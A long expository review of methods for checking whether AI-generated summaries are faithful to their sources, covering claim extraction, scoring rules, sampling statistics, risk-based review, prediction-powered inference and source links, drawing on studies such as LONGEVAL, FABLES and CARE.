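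- In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without. They spent about the same time editing both kinds, a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, though AI-assisted notes were ready hours earlier because work on them began sooner.

Researchers rarely measure checking time separately. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, notes that such figures are uncommon and cites an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulations. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* instead measured how much text changed. Editing altered about a third of each AI draft and nearly half of each physician's draft, but these figures don't show how long checking took, since a checker can spend ten minutes confirming a sentence and change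 nothing. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that reviewing 248 notes would take 3.1 hours by dividing their 44,589 words by a reading speed. That method is reasonable for a doctor who has just seen the patient and remembers the conversation. For a summary of an unfamiliar record, it would omit the time spent checking the record itself, which is the largest part of the work.

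A check may also be fast because it misses errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the quickest group had no source text, only an AI's explanation of each answer. They took 25 seconds per correct judgement but accepted 86.5% of the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones than either other group. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) therefore argues that a figure for time saved means little without a count of the extra errors that got through. Lijo also calculates how far checking limits the gain from AI in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. If a person reviews every output, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if the model takes no time. This implies that reviewing takes about 28% as long as doing the task.

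Lijo combines time and errors in a break-even cost, the cost per missed error at which the harm from errors cancels out the time saved. Suppose a clinic's AI summaries save 18 seconds per visit but let through one additional error in every 1,000 visits. The clinic saves five hours for each additional error. It comes out ahead if a typical error takes less than five hours to fix, as a wrong appointment date probably would, but not if the typical error is a missed allergy that puts a patient in hospital.

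## Judging a summary claim by claim

A checker who gives one verdict on a whole summary has to keep two dozen statements in mind while searching the source for support. Judging the claims one at a time makes each decision simpler and shows where the errors are, but the checker still has to do almost as much reading. How well it works depends on how the summary is split into claims and how the checker combines the verdicts.

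### Splitting a summary into claims

Krishna and colleagues found that many summary sentences contained too much information to judge with one verdict, so they split those sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks. Kim and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rewrite each summary as a list of claims. They told it to make every claim understandable without the summary, for instance by replacing pronouns with names, and to keep the relevant time, place and cause where possible. Prompts are still much like this. *MaxIM* (2026) includes one prompt for writing complete sentences that each express a single fact, with nouns in place of "they" and "it".

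Suppose a summary of the flood report contains this sentence:

> The Marsh Lane station failed on 3 February because debris had blocked its intake, and the committee wants both pumps replaced by 2028.

| Split into clauses | Rewritten as standalone claims |
|---|---|
| The Marsh Lane station failed on 3 February | The Marsh Lane pumping station failed on 3 February. |
| because debris had blocked its intake | Debris in the intake caused the Marsh Lane pumping station to fail on 3 February. |
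| and the committee wants both pumps replaced by 2028 | The committee wants both pumps at the Marsh Lane pumping station replaced by 2028. |

The clauses make sense only inside the summary, so Krishna and colleagues highlighted each one in place. Different people, or a program, can check the standalone claims without the summary. But a model rewrote those claims and may have changed their meaning.

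The third claim could be split again, into the replacement and the deadline. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that there is no natural place to stop. They divide a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York until they reach "California exists". Where a researcher stops affects the score. If the 2028 deadline is wrong, the same flood sentence has a precision of 0.67 with three claims, 0.75 with four, and 0.83 with six, after adding "the Marsh Lane station exists" and "there is a committee".

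*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a core statement together with its qualifiers, such as a date or a place, but judges each part separately. A claim with a wrong year loses one point, and its other parts can still be judged correct. On 157 AI-written biographies, this brought scores slightly closer to human ones than judging each claim as a whole did. With the paper's main model, the average difference was 0.082 instead of 0.092. However, the human scores also counted small facts, so a finer count was likely to match them better.

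### What splitting can lose or hide

The most common problem is lost context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker who finds him opposing regulation of something else would wrongly reject it. They suggest counting missing context as an error only if restoring it would change the verdict. Some claims in *FABLES* had more obvious gaps, despite the instructions to GPT-4. One begins "Their relationship evolves" and another "This revelation comes after", so each depends on the claim before it.

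A model can also add too much context. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger noticed that one extraction method sometimes added details to claims that were not in the original text. A checker might then blame the summary for an error that the extraction introduced. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, drops any ambiguous sentence it can't resolve from context. That may be reasonable when collecting claims for a test, but someone checking a summary needs to know that a sentence has two readings and that nobody has checked either.

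Other claims still contain several facts. One from *FABLES* is that Roman Kitt ends his engagement and goes after Iris Winnow to the front, which could be half right. Claims like this may partly explain the study's "partial support" label. In a biology example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a claim lists three effects of a gene variant on nerve cells. The first two are correct, but the third is that the variant causes some of the cells to degenerate, when in fact it delays their degeneration. An automatic checker accepted the whole claim and rejected the third part only when given that part alone.

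Splitting a summary into claims can also hide errors in how the claims are connected. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) describe a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the same statements suggest that it provoked the violence, even though each statement is true by itself.

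The researchers made 1,303 sets of summaries that give correct facts in the wrong order, using books and television transcripts averaging 4,200 words. GPT-4o mini broke a correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote them up in the new order as a smooth narrative. The researchers then measured how often a checker scored the correct summary above a shuffled one. FActScore, a widely used method that splits a text into small facts and checks each one, did so 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-4o mini did so 64.2% of the time when it judged the whole summary at once, the best result of any existing method. People rarely shuffle summaries on purpose, and GPT-4o mini is an old model, but even a better model couldn't detect the wrong order by checking single facts, because each fact is correct.

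Similar errors can occur when two people share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models sometimes combined true facts about different people into one false biography, and that claim-by-claim scores overrated the result. Such a mix-up could be dangerous in a summary of a medical record that covers a father and son with the same name.

After checking each claim, a checker should also read the summary straight through, treating words like "because" and "after that" as separate claims. Even then, true claims can together leave a false impression. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text may preserve its truth without preserving what a reader would infer from it.

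### How accurately models extract claims

Kim and colleagues checked by hand 100 of the claims GPT-4 had extracted and could trace all of them to the summary. In a separate check of 20 summaries, GPT-4 left out 14 of their 371 sentences. Twelve of these were generic, such as one about a narrative that "unfolds with intrigue", and the other two held minor details. GPT-4 also left out a few clauses.

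Later results are similar. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 AI answers and found one that misstated the answer, 13 that weren't clear by themselves and three omissions. Metropolitansky and Larson report that the original text supported 99% of Claimify's claims. Their judge was a model that had disagreed with them on 5 of 80 test claims, so it isn't precise enough to measure a 1% error rate.

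Methods for extracting claims make more errors on harder material. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger had two models judge the claims that three methods extracted. On biographies, at least 99% of each method's claims were true to the text. On long answers about subjects such as virology and psychology, the share ranged from 91% to 98.5%, and the method that forced every fact into a subject, a relation and an object did worst.

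Of these studies, only *FABLES*, by Kim and colleagues, tested summaries of long documents. It found that only 2% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries were unfaithful. When a summariser makes so few errors, even a 1% error rate in splitting summaries into claims could account for a noticeable share of the apparent errors. It seems worth comparing every rejected claim with the summary sentence it came from, which takes a few seconds.

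Splitting doesn't always make automatic checkers more accurate either. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger gave two models short claims and the relevant evidence. Both models did best when they judged each claim whole, with F1 scores of 86 and 88, compared with 81 to 86 for the three splitting methods. Splitting led to more false alarms because the whole claim failed if a model rejected one small part. The test favoured judging claims whole, since most were about a sentence long and the models didn't have to search for evidence, so the result may not hold for a 600-token summary.

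### Whole-summary ratings against clause judgements

The main evidence on human checkers comes from Krishna and colleagues' *LONGEVAL*. *LONGEVAL* first surveys 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, that tested summarisation models on datasets with summaries of at least 150 words. Of these papers, 73% did not evaluate any long summaries by hand, including 17 that evaluated only short ones. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 used judgements of whole summaries, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

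The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries from two collections. SQuALITY has science fiction stories averaging 5,194 words, and PubMed has biomedical articles averaging 3,092. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. Three annotators rated each summary as a whole, and three annotators judged every clause as supported or not. Each annotator's clause score for a summary was the percentage of its clauses they judged supported. The table gives the typical spread (standard deviation) in annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

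| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Judged by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

For the last row, the researchers stopped the models from copying any six consecutive words from the article. Clause judgements had the smallest advantage there, perhaps because the summaries contained fewer copied clauses, which are easy to confirm. Current models copy less than the models in this study, so that row may be the better guide to them.

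A smaller spread doesn't mean that people agreed on what was wrong. If one annotator rejects two clauses out of 20 and another rejects two different ones, both give a score of 90. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones, so they did agree, but less than the scores suggest. The whole-summary raters also had to decide what a 60 or an 80 means, which the clause annotators didn't, and the two groups were different people, at least for the biomedical articles. Both approaches ranked the summarisers in the same order, so the gain was in precision, which lets a researcher reach a firm result with fewer summaries.

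The annotators were freelancers who had passed a screening test. In early trials, ordinary crowd workers judged only 62% of clauses correctly, compared with 90% for the freelancers. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Judging a summary clause by clause therefore still requires careful readers.

The summarisers were BART, LongT5 and BigBird, which are much older and weaker than current models, and the researchers describe systems of the time as full of errors. When nearly every clause is faithful, almost all scores will be close to 100, and it is hard to tell from their spread which annotators noticed the one error. The researchers also tested judging only some of the clauses and highlighting likely source passages for annotators.

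### When one unfaithful claim is enough

Once each claim has a score of 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), there are two obvious ways to score the summary. The all-claims rule takes the lowest claim score, so a summary is faithful only if every claim in it is. The other way is to average the claim scores, which gives precision, the share of claims that are faithful. A summary with one unfaithful claim out of 23 scores 0 under the all-claims rule and 0.96 on average.

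Longer summaries are more likely to fail the all-claims rule. If each claim has a probability p of being faithful and errors are independent, a summary with n claims is fully faithful with probability pⁿ. When p is 90%, a summary with 23 claims has about a 9% chance of being fully faithful. When p is 99%, a summary with 25 claims has about a 78% chance, so more than one in five such summaries would still contain an error.

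In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors are independent in biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory. The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. This supports the formula's assumption of independence within a single text, although the texts weren't summaries.

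The formula is less accurate across different texts. If errors were independent and occurred at the rates in *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus should have produced two or three fully faithful summaries out of 24, and the other four models together probably none. Claude 3 Opus produced none, which could be chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo produced two and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral one each. Some books are probably easier to summarise than others, and some readers more lenient. This variation makes perfect summaries more common than the formula predicts. If half of a model's summaries have no errors and the other half are 80% faithful, the average is 90%, and at least half the summaries are perfect, compared with the 9% that the formula predicts from that average.

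Which score is better depends on the use. A doctor who will act on any line of a summary needs every line to be right, so the all-claims rule fits. The rule is a poor way to compare two models, because it gives a summary with one small error the same score as one with ten made-up claims.

### Do people apply the rule?

Many collections for testing automatic checkers have a single human verdict per summary, and researchers usually assume that "faithful" means every claim passed. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested that assumption in *Averaging Bias*. They had five small open models score each sentence of the summaries in four collections, then measured how closely each summary's lowest and average sentence scores tracked the human verdict. If people call a summary faithful only when every claim passes, and the models are accurate enough, the lowest score should track the verdict better than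 the average does.

The researchers also looked at summaries that people had accepted but in which each of the five models had faulted at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. They reread up to 25 of these summaries per collection and judged the sentences that all five models had flagged.

| Collection | Sentences per summary | Models for which the average tracked better | Accepted summaries faulted by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
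|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, news | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other texts | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average tracked human verdicts better for all five models in two collections, but results were mixed in the other two, including DiverSumm, which has the longest summaries. The clear results come from the two less suitable collections. The second AggreFact set consists largely of texts other than summaries, such as answers to questions, and more than half of the sentences the researchers labelled by hand in it were fragments or unclear. In HaluEval, the "faithful" half contains the original reference summaries and the other half contains altered counterparts, so the labels seem to reflect how the collection was built more than how anyone judged it.

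The method also needs fairly accurate models, because a single false alarm brings the lowest score down to 0. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors the test can tolerate and estimated that all five models stayed within that limit. For the two AggreFact sets, though, the margins of error around most of those estimates extend past the limit.

The rereading is more convincing, since 61 of the 78 flagged sentences turned out to be unfaithful. It shows that people accepted summaries containing errors, but not why. They may have noticed an error and accepted the summary because the rest was fine, as "averaging" suggests, or they may have missed the error. Someone who applies the strict rule but misses half the errors will also reject summaries more often when they contain more errors, and so will look like someone who averages. The annotators in *STORYSUMM* judged every sentence and still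 missed 25 of 60 unfaithful summaries, so missed errors probably explain a good part of the result.

The average again tracked the human verdict better when Zhang and colleagues split single sentences from *TofuEval* and another collection into about five claims each, this time in all ten comparisons. In *TofuEval*, all five models faulted a claim in 13.9% of the sentences that linguists had accepted, and the researchers confirmed the error in four of the ten they reread. One sentence gave a council resolution the number 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another stated that the city would provide land for housing, when staff had only recommended approving the terms. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but if four in ten is typical, between 5% and 6% of the accepted sentences contain an error, and the error rates reported for *TofuEval* are too low.

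Either explanation is a reason to distrust a single "looks fine" verdict on a long summary. Asking for a verdict on each claim makes it harder to overlook or excuse an error.

### Whether some claims should count for more

A simple average counts all errors equally, whether the summary gets a drug dose or a street name wrong. Weighting the claims by importance can fix this. The score is then the total weight of the faithful claims divided by the total weight of all claims. In the original flood summary, four of the five claims were faithful, so the precision was 0.8. The unfaithful claim was that poor maintenance caused the failure. If that claim counts three times as much as each of the others, the score falls to 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57.

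Krishna and colleagues gave every clause the same weight but suggest two ways to weight clauses by importance. In medical summaries, claims about a study's patients, treatment, comparison and outcome could count for more. The older Pyramid method weights a piece of content by how many human-written summaries include it, but this requires several human summaries of the same source, which hardly anyone has for a long document. The researchers also doubt that one definition of importance could work across fields, because importance depends on what the reader wants.

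Even if every claim gets equal weight, some facts count more than others, because a fact that the model splits into three claims counts three times. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies with the club Corinthians. Their method attached the club to both trophies, so the club would have counted twice if they hadn't removed duplicates.

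Annotators can also disagree about the weights, and a weighted score is harder to interpret than a plain percentage. Someone checking a single summary is probably better off skipping the score and listing the unfaithful claims, with the most serious first. An organisation that checks many summaries could decide in advance which kinds of claim must always be right, such as doses and allergies in a hospital, and reject any summary that gets one wrong. It could still use the plain average for everything else.

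## Checking only some of the claims

Judging all 24 claims in a summary takes between 16 minutes and a little over two hours, based on the times in *LONGEVAL* and *FABLES*. Judging only some of them is faster, but whether this works depends on what the check is for. A hospital choosing between two summarising tools can use a random sample of claims to estimate how often each makes errors across hundreds of summaries. A sample is much less useful to a doctor about to act on one summary, who needs to know whether that summary contains an error.

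### Estimating how faithful a system is

The margin of error for a sampled percentage is about 2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of faithful claims and n is the number judged. If 95% of 400 randomly chosen claims are faithful, the system's true rate is probably between 93% and 97%. The total number of claims isn't in the formula, so 400 is enough for this precision even if the system has written 50,000 summaries. But the formula assumes the claims are independent, and if some sources are harder to summarise than others, 400 claims from 16 summaries will give a less reliable estimate.

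Krishna and colleagues tested checking only some of the clauses in each summary. They already had three annotators' verdicts on every clause of their summaries of stories and biomedical articles, so they simulated a lighter workload by discarding some of the verdicts. They kept the verdicts on a random share of each summary's clauses, from 10% to 90%, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They drew a different random subset for each annotator, because early trials were less accurate when all three judged the same clauses.

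Ranking the summaries on half the clauses gave a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses. If no scores tie, 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the verdicts used for the partial scores also count towards the full scores. Also, when three people each judge a different half, about 88% of the clauses get at least one verdict, compared with 50% when one person judges half.

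The annotators' scores for the same summary also varied more, with a standard deviation 30–40% larger than when they judged every clause. For stories, the scores still varied less than ratings of the whole summary, however few clauses the annotators judged. For biomedical articles, the scores varied more than ratings of the whole summary when the annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

Comparing systems with low error rates takes larger samples. A researcher needs about 200 claims from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 claims from each.

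### Deciding whether to rely on one summary

Suppose a summary has 25 claims, of which 2 are unfaithful, and a checker picks 12 at random and judges them all correctly. The two unfaithful claims could be any of 300 pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2). The checker misses both only if both are among the 13 unchecked claims, which contain 78 pairs (13 × 12 ÷ 2). The chance of missing both is therefore 78/300, or 26%. If only one claim is unfaithful, the chance of missing it is 13/25, or 52%.

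If K of a summary's N claims are unfaithful, a checker who checks n different claims chosen at random misses every error with probability C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table gives this probability for a summary of 25 claims.

| Claims checked | 1 unfaithful | 2 unfaithful | 5 unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 63% | 29% |
| 12 | 52% | 26% | 2% |
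| 20 | 20% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Checking a sample of claims is more likely to expose a summary with many errors than to find a single error. In a summary with 25 claims, a checker who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one error has to judge 11 claims if five are unfaithful, but 24 if only one is. Checkers also misjudge some of the claims they look at. If they recognise four out of five errors, the chance of missing a single error after checking 12 claims rises from 52% to 62%.

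An error in the sample is a good reason to check the rest of the summary or reject it, but a sample without errors is harder to interpret. If a system's error rate is p, the chance that n independent claims are all faithful is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 claims without an error, a researcher can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below 1%, but after 30, only that it is below 10%.

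If 12 claims checked from a single summary are all faithful, the upper limit on its share of unfaithful claims is 25%. The exact formula for drawing 12 claims from 25 gives a slightly tighter limit, ruling out five or more unfaithful claims at the 95% level, but not four.

### Why better models make sampling less useful

The next table assumes that errors are independent and that a checker samples 12 of a summary's 25 claims.

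| The model's error rate | Summary contains an error | Sample finds an error | If the sample finds none, an error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 72% | 75% |
| 2% | 40% | 22% | 23% |
| 1% | 22% | 11% | 12% |

With an error rate of 10%, the sample exposes most of the faulty summaries. With a rate of 1%, the sample contains no errors in 89% of summaries, but 12% of those still have an error among the 13 unchecked claims. Any 13 claims from this model have the same 12% chance of including an error, so checking the other 12 told the checker nothing about the unchecked ones. A clean sample is evidence about the unchecked claims only if errors cluster in some summaries, as they probably did in *FABLES*.

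In 2023, Krishna and colleagues warned that judging only some of a summary's clauses might not reveal problems if the summary had very few errors, but they thought the practice acceptable for the error-prone systems of the time.

### Choosing claims by risk or importance

A checker can improve on a random sample by choosing the claims most likely to be wrong. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested this on medical summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from five kinds of source. GPT-5-mini scored how well the source supported each sentence, and the system flagged every sentence that scored at or below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using example documents, aiming to miss unsupported sentences in at most 15% of documents.

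The system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences, depending on the kind of source, and caught 83% to 95% of the sentences GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. A random selection of the same size would catch 8% to 24% of them on average. It also flagged 88% of the sentences that two clinicians called unsupported in a set of 46 documents, though most of those documents were also used to set the threshold. In one summary of 33 sentences, the system flagged both of the unsupported sentences and four supported ones.

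The saving was smaller with stronger summarisers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries, the system had to flag between 37% and 62% of sentences to stay within the limit. Bedi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini judged more of these models' sentences only partly supported. A threshold may also fail on longer documents. In one set of hospital records, a threshold set on the shorter records let an unsupported sentence through in 17.5% of the longer ones.

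In a small trial, three of the researchers, all clinicians, reviewed 75 summaries, about half of them with flags. A review took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. The clinicians were also looking for omissions, so they had to read the source either way. They corrected unsupported sentences no more often when the sentences were flagged.

Disagreement between automatic checkers is another sign that a claim may be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims from AI answers about heart disease, all of which an automatic checker had accepted. Of the claims that a second model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. The errors were subtle, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

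A sample chosen by risk gives a misleading error rate unless the researcher corrects for how the claims were selected. The experts found 5 errors in the 100 claims, but disputed claims were a larger share of the sample than of the 14,274 claims the checker had accepted. Weighting each group by its share of all the accepted claims lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

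Risk alone takes no account of how much harm an error would do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking items by

> chance of being wrong × ease of correction × seriousness ÷ cost of review

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. Reviewing 144 answers (20%) at random leaves 80% of the 360 wrong ones unchecked. Reviewing the 144 ranked highest by risk left about 60% unchecked, close to the minimum possible with that many reviews. Ranking by the full formula left the same share unchecked, but about 102 of the wrong answers it selected could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with 43 under risk ranking.

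However, the full formula left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run it skipped every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because Park and colleagues had rated such errors as hard to correct. That seems a poor reason to skip a claim in a summary, since a checker can delete a claim they can't correct.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) chose claims by both importance and risk. A long AI research report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single one can take hours to verify, so they asked experts with PhD-level training to judge 40 claims from each report. They don't compare this selection with a random one. They hid test claims with known answers among the 40, and the experts judged only 60.8% of these correctly, although the reports were in their own fields. Checking claims against the scientific literature, as these experts did, is harder than checking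 them against one source, but in either case choosing the right claims is of little use if the checker misjudges them.

### Combining a human sample with an automatic checker

An automatic checker can judge every claim a system writes, but its average verdict may be too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct that average:

> estimate = checker's average on the unsampled claims + (people's average − checker's average on the sample)

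Suppose a system has written 2,000 claims. People judge a random 200 and accept 94% of them. The checker accepts 88% of the same 200 and 90% of the other 1,800. The checker's acceptance rate on the sample was 6 points too low, so we add 6 points to 90% and estimate 96%. This is higher than the people's 94% because the checker accepted a smaller share of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sampled claims were slightly worse.

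The method is unbiased even if the checker is biased, because researchers use the human sample to measure that bias. They can also multiply the checker's scores by a weight. A weight of 0 ignores the checker, and the example uses a weight of 1. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proves this for comparisons between two systems. In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the sample.

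Gao and colleagues also derive how much human work this saves. If the checker judges many more items than people do, the share of human judgements saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the human judgements, and one of 0.3 saves 9%. When two systems are compared, the correlation is between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their automatic scores. They tested the method on machine translation.

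Results on summaries have varied. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reduced costs by only 7–13% on summarisation and question answering, and proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same automatic scores and human judgements. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) did much better with a model trained to judge whether a source supports a summary. The researchers divided 2,727 summaries from the Seahorse collection into ten groups by the model's score, corrected each group's estimate separately, and had people judge more summaries from the groups where the model was less certain. With 300 human ratings, the overall estimate was about as precise as one from 600 ratings without the model.

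*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) reports only small gains on Seahorse from a related method and attributes them to a weak checker, so the doubling may not carry over to other set-ups. How much the method would save with individual claims is also uncertain, because people rated whole summaries in both studies.

Rare errors reduce the saving here too. A checker might catch 80% of unfaithful claims and wrongly reject 5% of faithful ones. If a fifth of the claims are unfaithful, its verdicts correlate at 0.75 with correct human verdicts, which saves 56% of the human work. If only 2% are unfaithful, the correlation falls to 0.43 and the saving to 18%, because most of the checker's rejections are now false alarms. The method also corrects only the average, so a doctor can't use it to find which claims in a particular summary are wrong.

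### How much reading a sample saves

Sampling reduces the number of claims to judge, but a checker may still have to read most of the source. At the *FABLES* rate of 5.4 minutes per claim, judging 12 claims instead of 24 saves 65 minutes. That is 43% of the time needed to check a summary of a 5,200-word story, but only 13% for a novel, where reading takes up most of the time. Stopping after finding the last supporting passage saves little reading. If the passages fall at random points, a checker must read an average of 92% of the source for 12 claims, compared with 96% for 24 and 75% for three.

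The first claims also take the longest to check. Krishna and colleagues had annotators look for planted errors in story summaries, and the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds overall. The annotators got faster as they came to know the story, so judging a fifth of the clauses would take well over a fifth of the time.

For long sources, checking every claim in a sample of summaries therefore makes more sense than checking a sample of claims in each summary. In 40 hours, one person could read four or five novels and judge every claim in a summary of each, about 112 claims in all. Judging only half the claims in each summary would leave time for less than one more novel and reduce the total to about 64.

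## Links from summary sentences to source passages

A source link points from a phrase or sentence of a summary to the passage that should support it. The first sentence of the flood summary might link to page 12 of the report and the last to its final chapter, so a checker could read two short passages instead of 120 pages. Links cut checking time in several trials with short documents, but in the one trial with a fairly long story, they made checkers neither faster overall nor more accurate.

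### Making links before, during or after writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, choose the source passages first and then have a model write from them. With the flood report, the method would work like this:

1. A model copies out the passages worth including, word for word. It might pick the sentence about the failure on page 12, the one about debris on page 31 and the recommendation in the final chapter. Software then searches the report for each copied passage and discards any it can't find.
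2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the summary. The passages from pages 12 and 31 could form one group and the recommendation another.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time. For each, it receives the source text with that group of passages highlighted, plus the summary sentences it has already written. From the first group it might write "The Marsh Lane station failed on 3 February because debris had blocked its intake."
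4. Software links each sentence to the passages in its group.

The version the researchers tested with people combines steps 2 and 3 in a single request. The search in step 1 removes invented quotations, but the model can still add details from the surrounding text in step 3.

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that also selects material before writing, but works with claims instead of passages. A model breaks each source document into single claims and copies a quotation for each. Software then finds the quotation in the document and records its position, because models are unreliable at counting positions. The system merges claims from different documents that mean the same thing, so one summary sentence can link to all the documents that support it. In a test on 450 facts that each appeared in at least two news articles, the system found 64% of the supporting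 sources, compared with 38% for the method of Slobodkin and colleagues.

A model can instead cite as it writes. Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to do this in *sui-1*. Software gives every sentence of the source an eight-character tag, and the model writes the matching tag after each claim. The model can read 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, at once. For longer documents, it summarises parts and merges the results while keeping the tags, so the merged summary still links directly to the original text.

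The third method, matching passages to a finished summary, works with any summary, including one written by a person. In *Traceable Text* (2024), Kambhamettu, Flores and Head make three requests to GPT-4, to write the summary, split it into claims and find each claim's source passage. Smaller programs can also do the matching. Krishna and colleagues tried eight of them on 125 clauses from human-written summaries of stories. The best, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its first three suggestions 61% of the time, compared with 38% for the keyword formula BM25.

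*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of linking summary sentences to source passages. One used a model that estimates whether one sentence entails another, and the other used a model that finds sentences of similar meaning. Three analysts judged 30 pairings and found more support in the passages chosen by similarity, although entailment sounds like the better criterion. A summary sentence often combines several source sentences, so there may be no single one that entails it. The test was small and dates from 2023.

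Links added after the writing show where the source supports a claim, but not necessarily where the model got it. This doesn't matter for judging faithfulness. Guan tested whether the order affects accuracy by running the same system with links added afterwards. A separate model judged 79% of those citations correct, compared with 84% when the links were fixed beforehand. However, 11% of the sentences ended up without a link. A missing link can be a useful warning to a checker that a sentence may be unfaithful, and a method that links every sentence doesn't provide it.

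### Whether the linked passage is enough

Suppose a summary contains the sentence about debris from step 3. The table shows where a link from it might lead.

| The link leads to | The passage exists | It concerns the claim | It supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag that belongs to no sentence | no | no | no |
| The list of committee members | yes | no | no |
| Page 12, on the failure and its date | yes | yes | no, the cause is missing |
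| Pages 12 and 31 | yes | yes | yes |

A link can also help when the passage contradicts the claim. If "Poor maintenance caused the failure" links to page 31, the checker finds the committee's statement that it saw no evidence of poor maintenance.

Software can guarantee that a passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. Guan makes this distinction and lists what can still go wrong in the new system. The model may misread a passage when it extracts a claim, or supply the wrong name or date when it makes the claim understandable on its own. If a quotation occurs twice in a document, the software may pick the wrong occurrence. The system may merge two claims that differ slightly, and its automatic checker may approve a bad link.

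Droste and colleagues likewise kept only the training examples whose tags all existed in the source, which was 95.2% of them. None of their five main scores measures whether the tagged sentence supports the claim. In an example in their paper, a summary sentence about a ministry announcing significant revisions to the budget links to a source sentence that begins "The Federal Government has submitted the draft budget". The part shown doesn't mention revisions. Learning to cite also didn't make the model more faithful. It passed 90.5% of the checks for unsupported content, the same as the model it was built from.

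Several studies had people judge whether the linked text was enough.

| Study | Links | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | GPT-4's matches in medical notes | Links completely correct | 81% |
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Short passages from news articles | Summary sentences fully supported | 80% |
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Whole news articles | Summary sentences fully supported | 89% |
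| Guan | Quotations behind merged claims, news | Claims fully supported | 89% |
| Guan | Passages cited by an ordinary model, news | Claims fully supported | 68% |

In the study by Slobodkin and colleagues, about 42% of 109 sentences that annotators rejected had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. In *Traceable Text*, clinicians judged 12 of 159 links incorrect, mostly because the summary was wrong. Another 18 links had smaller problems. For example, one linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both.

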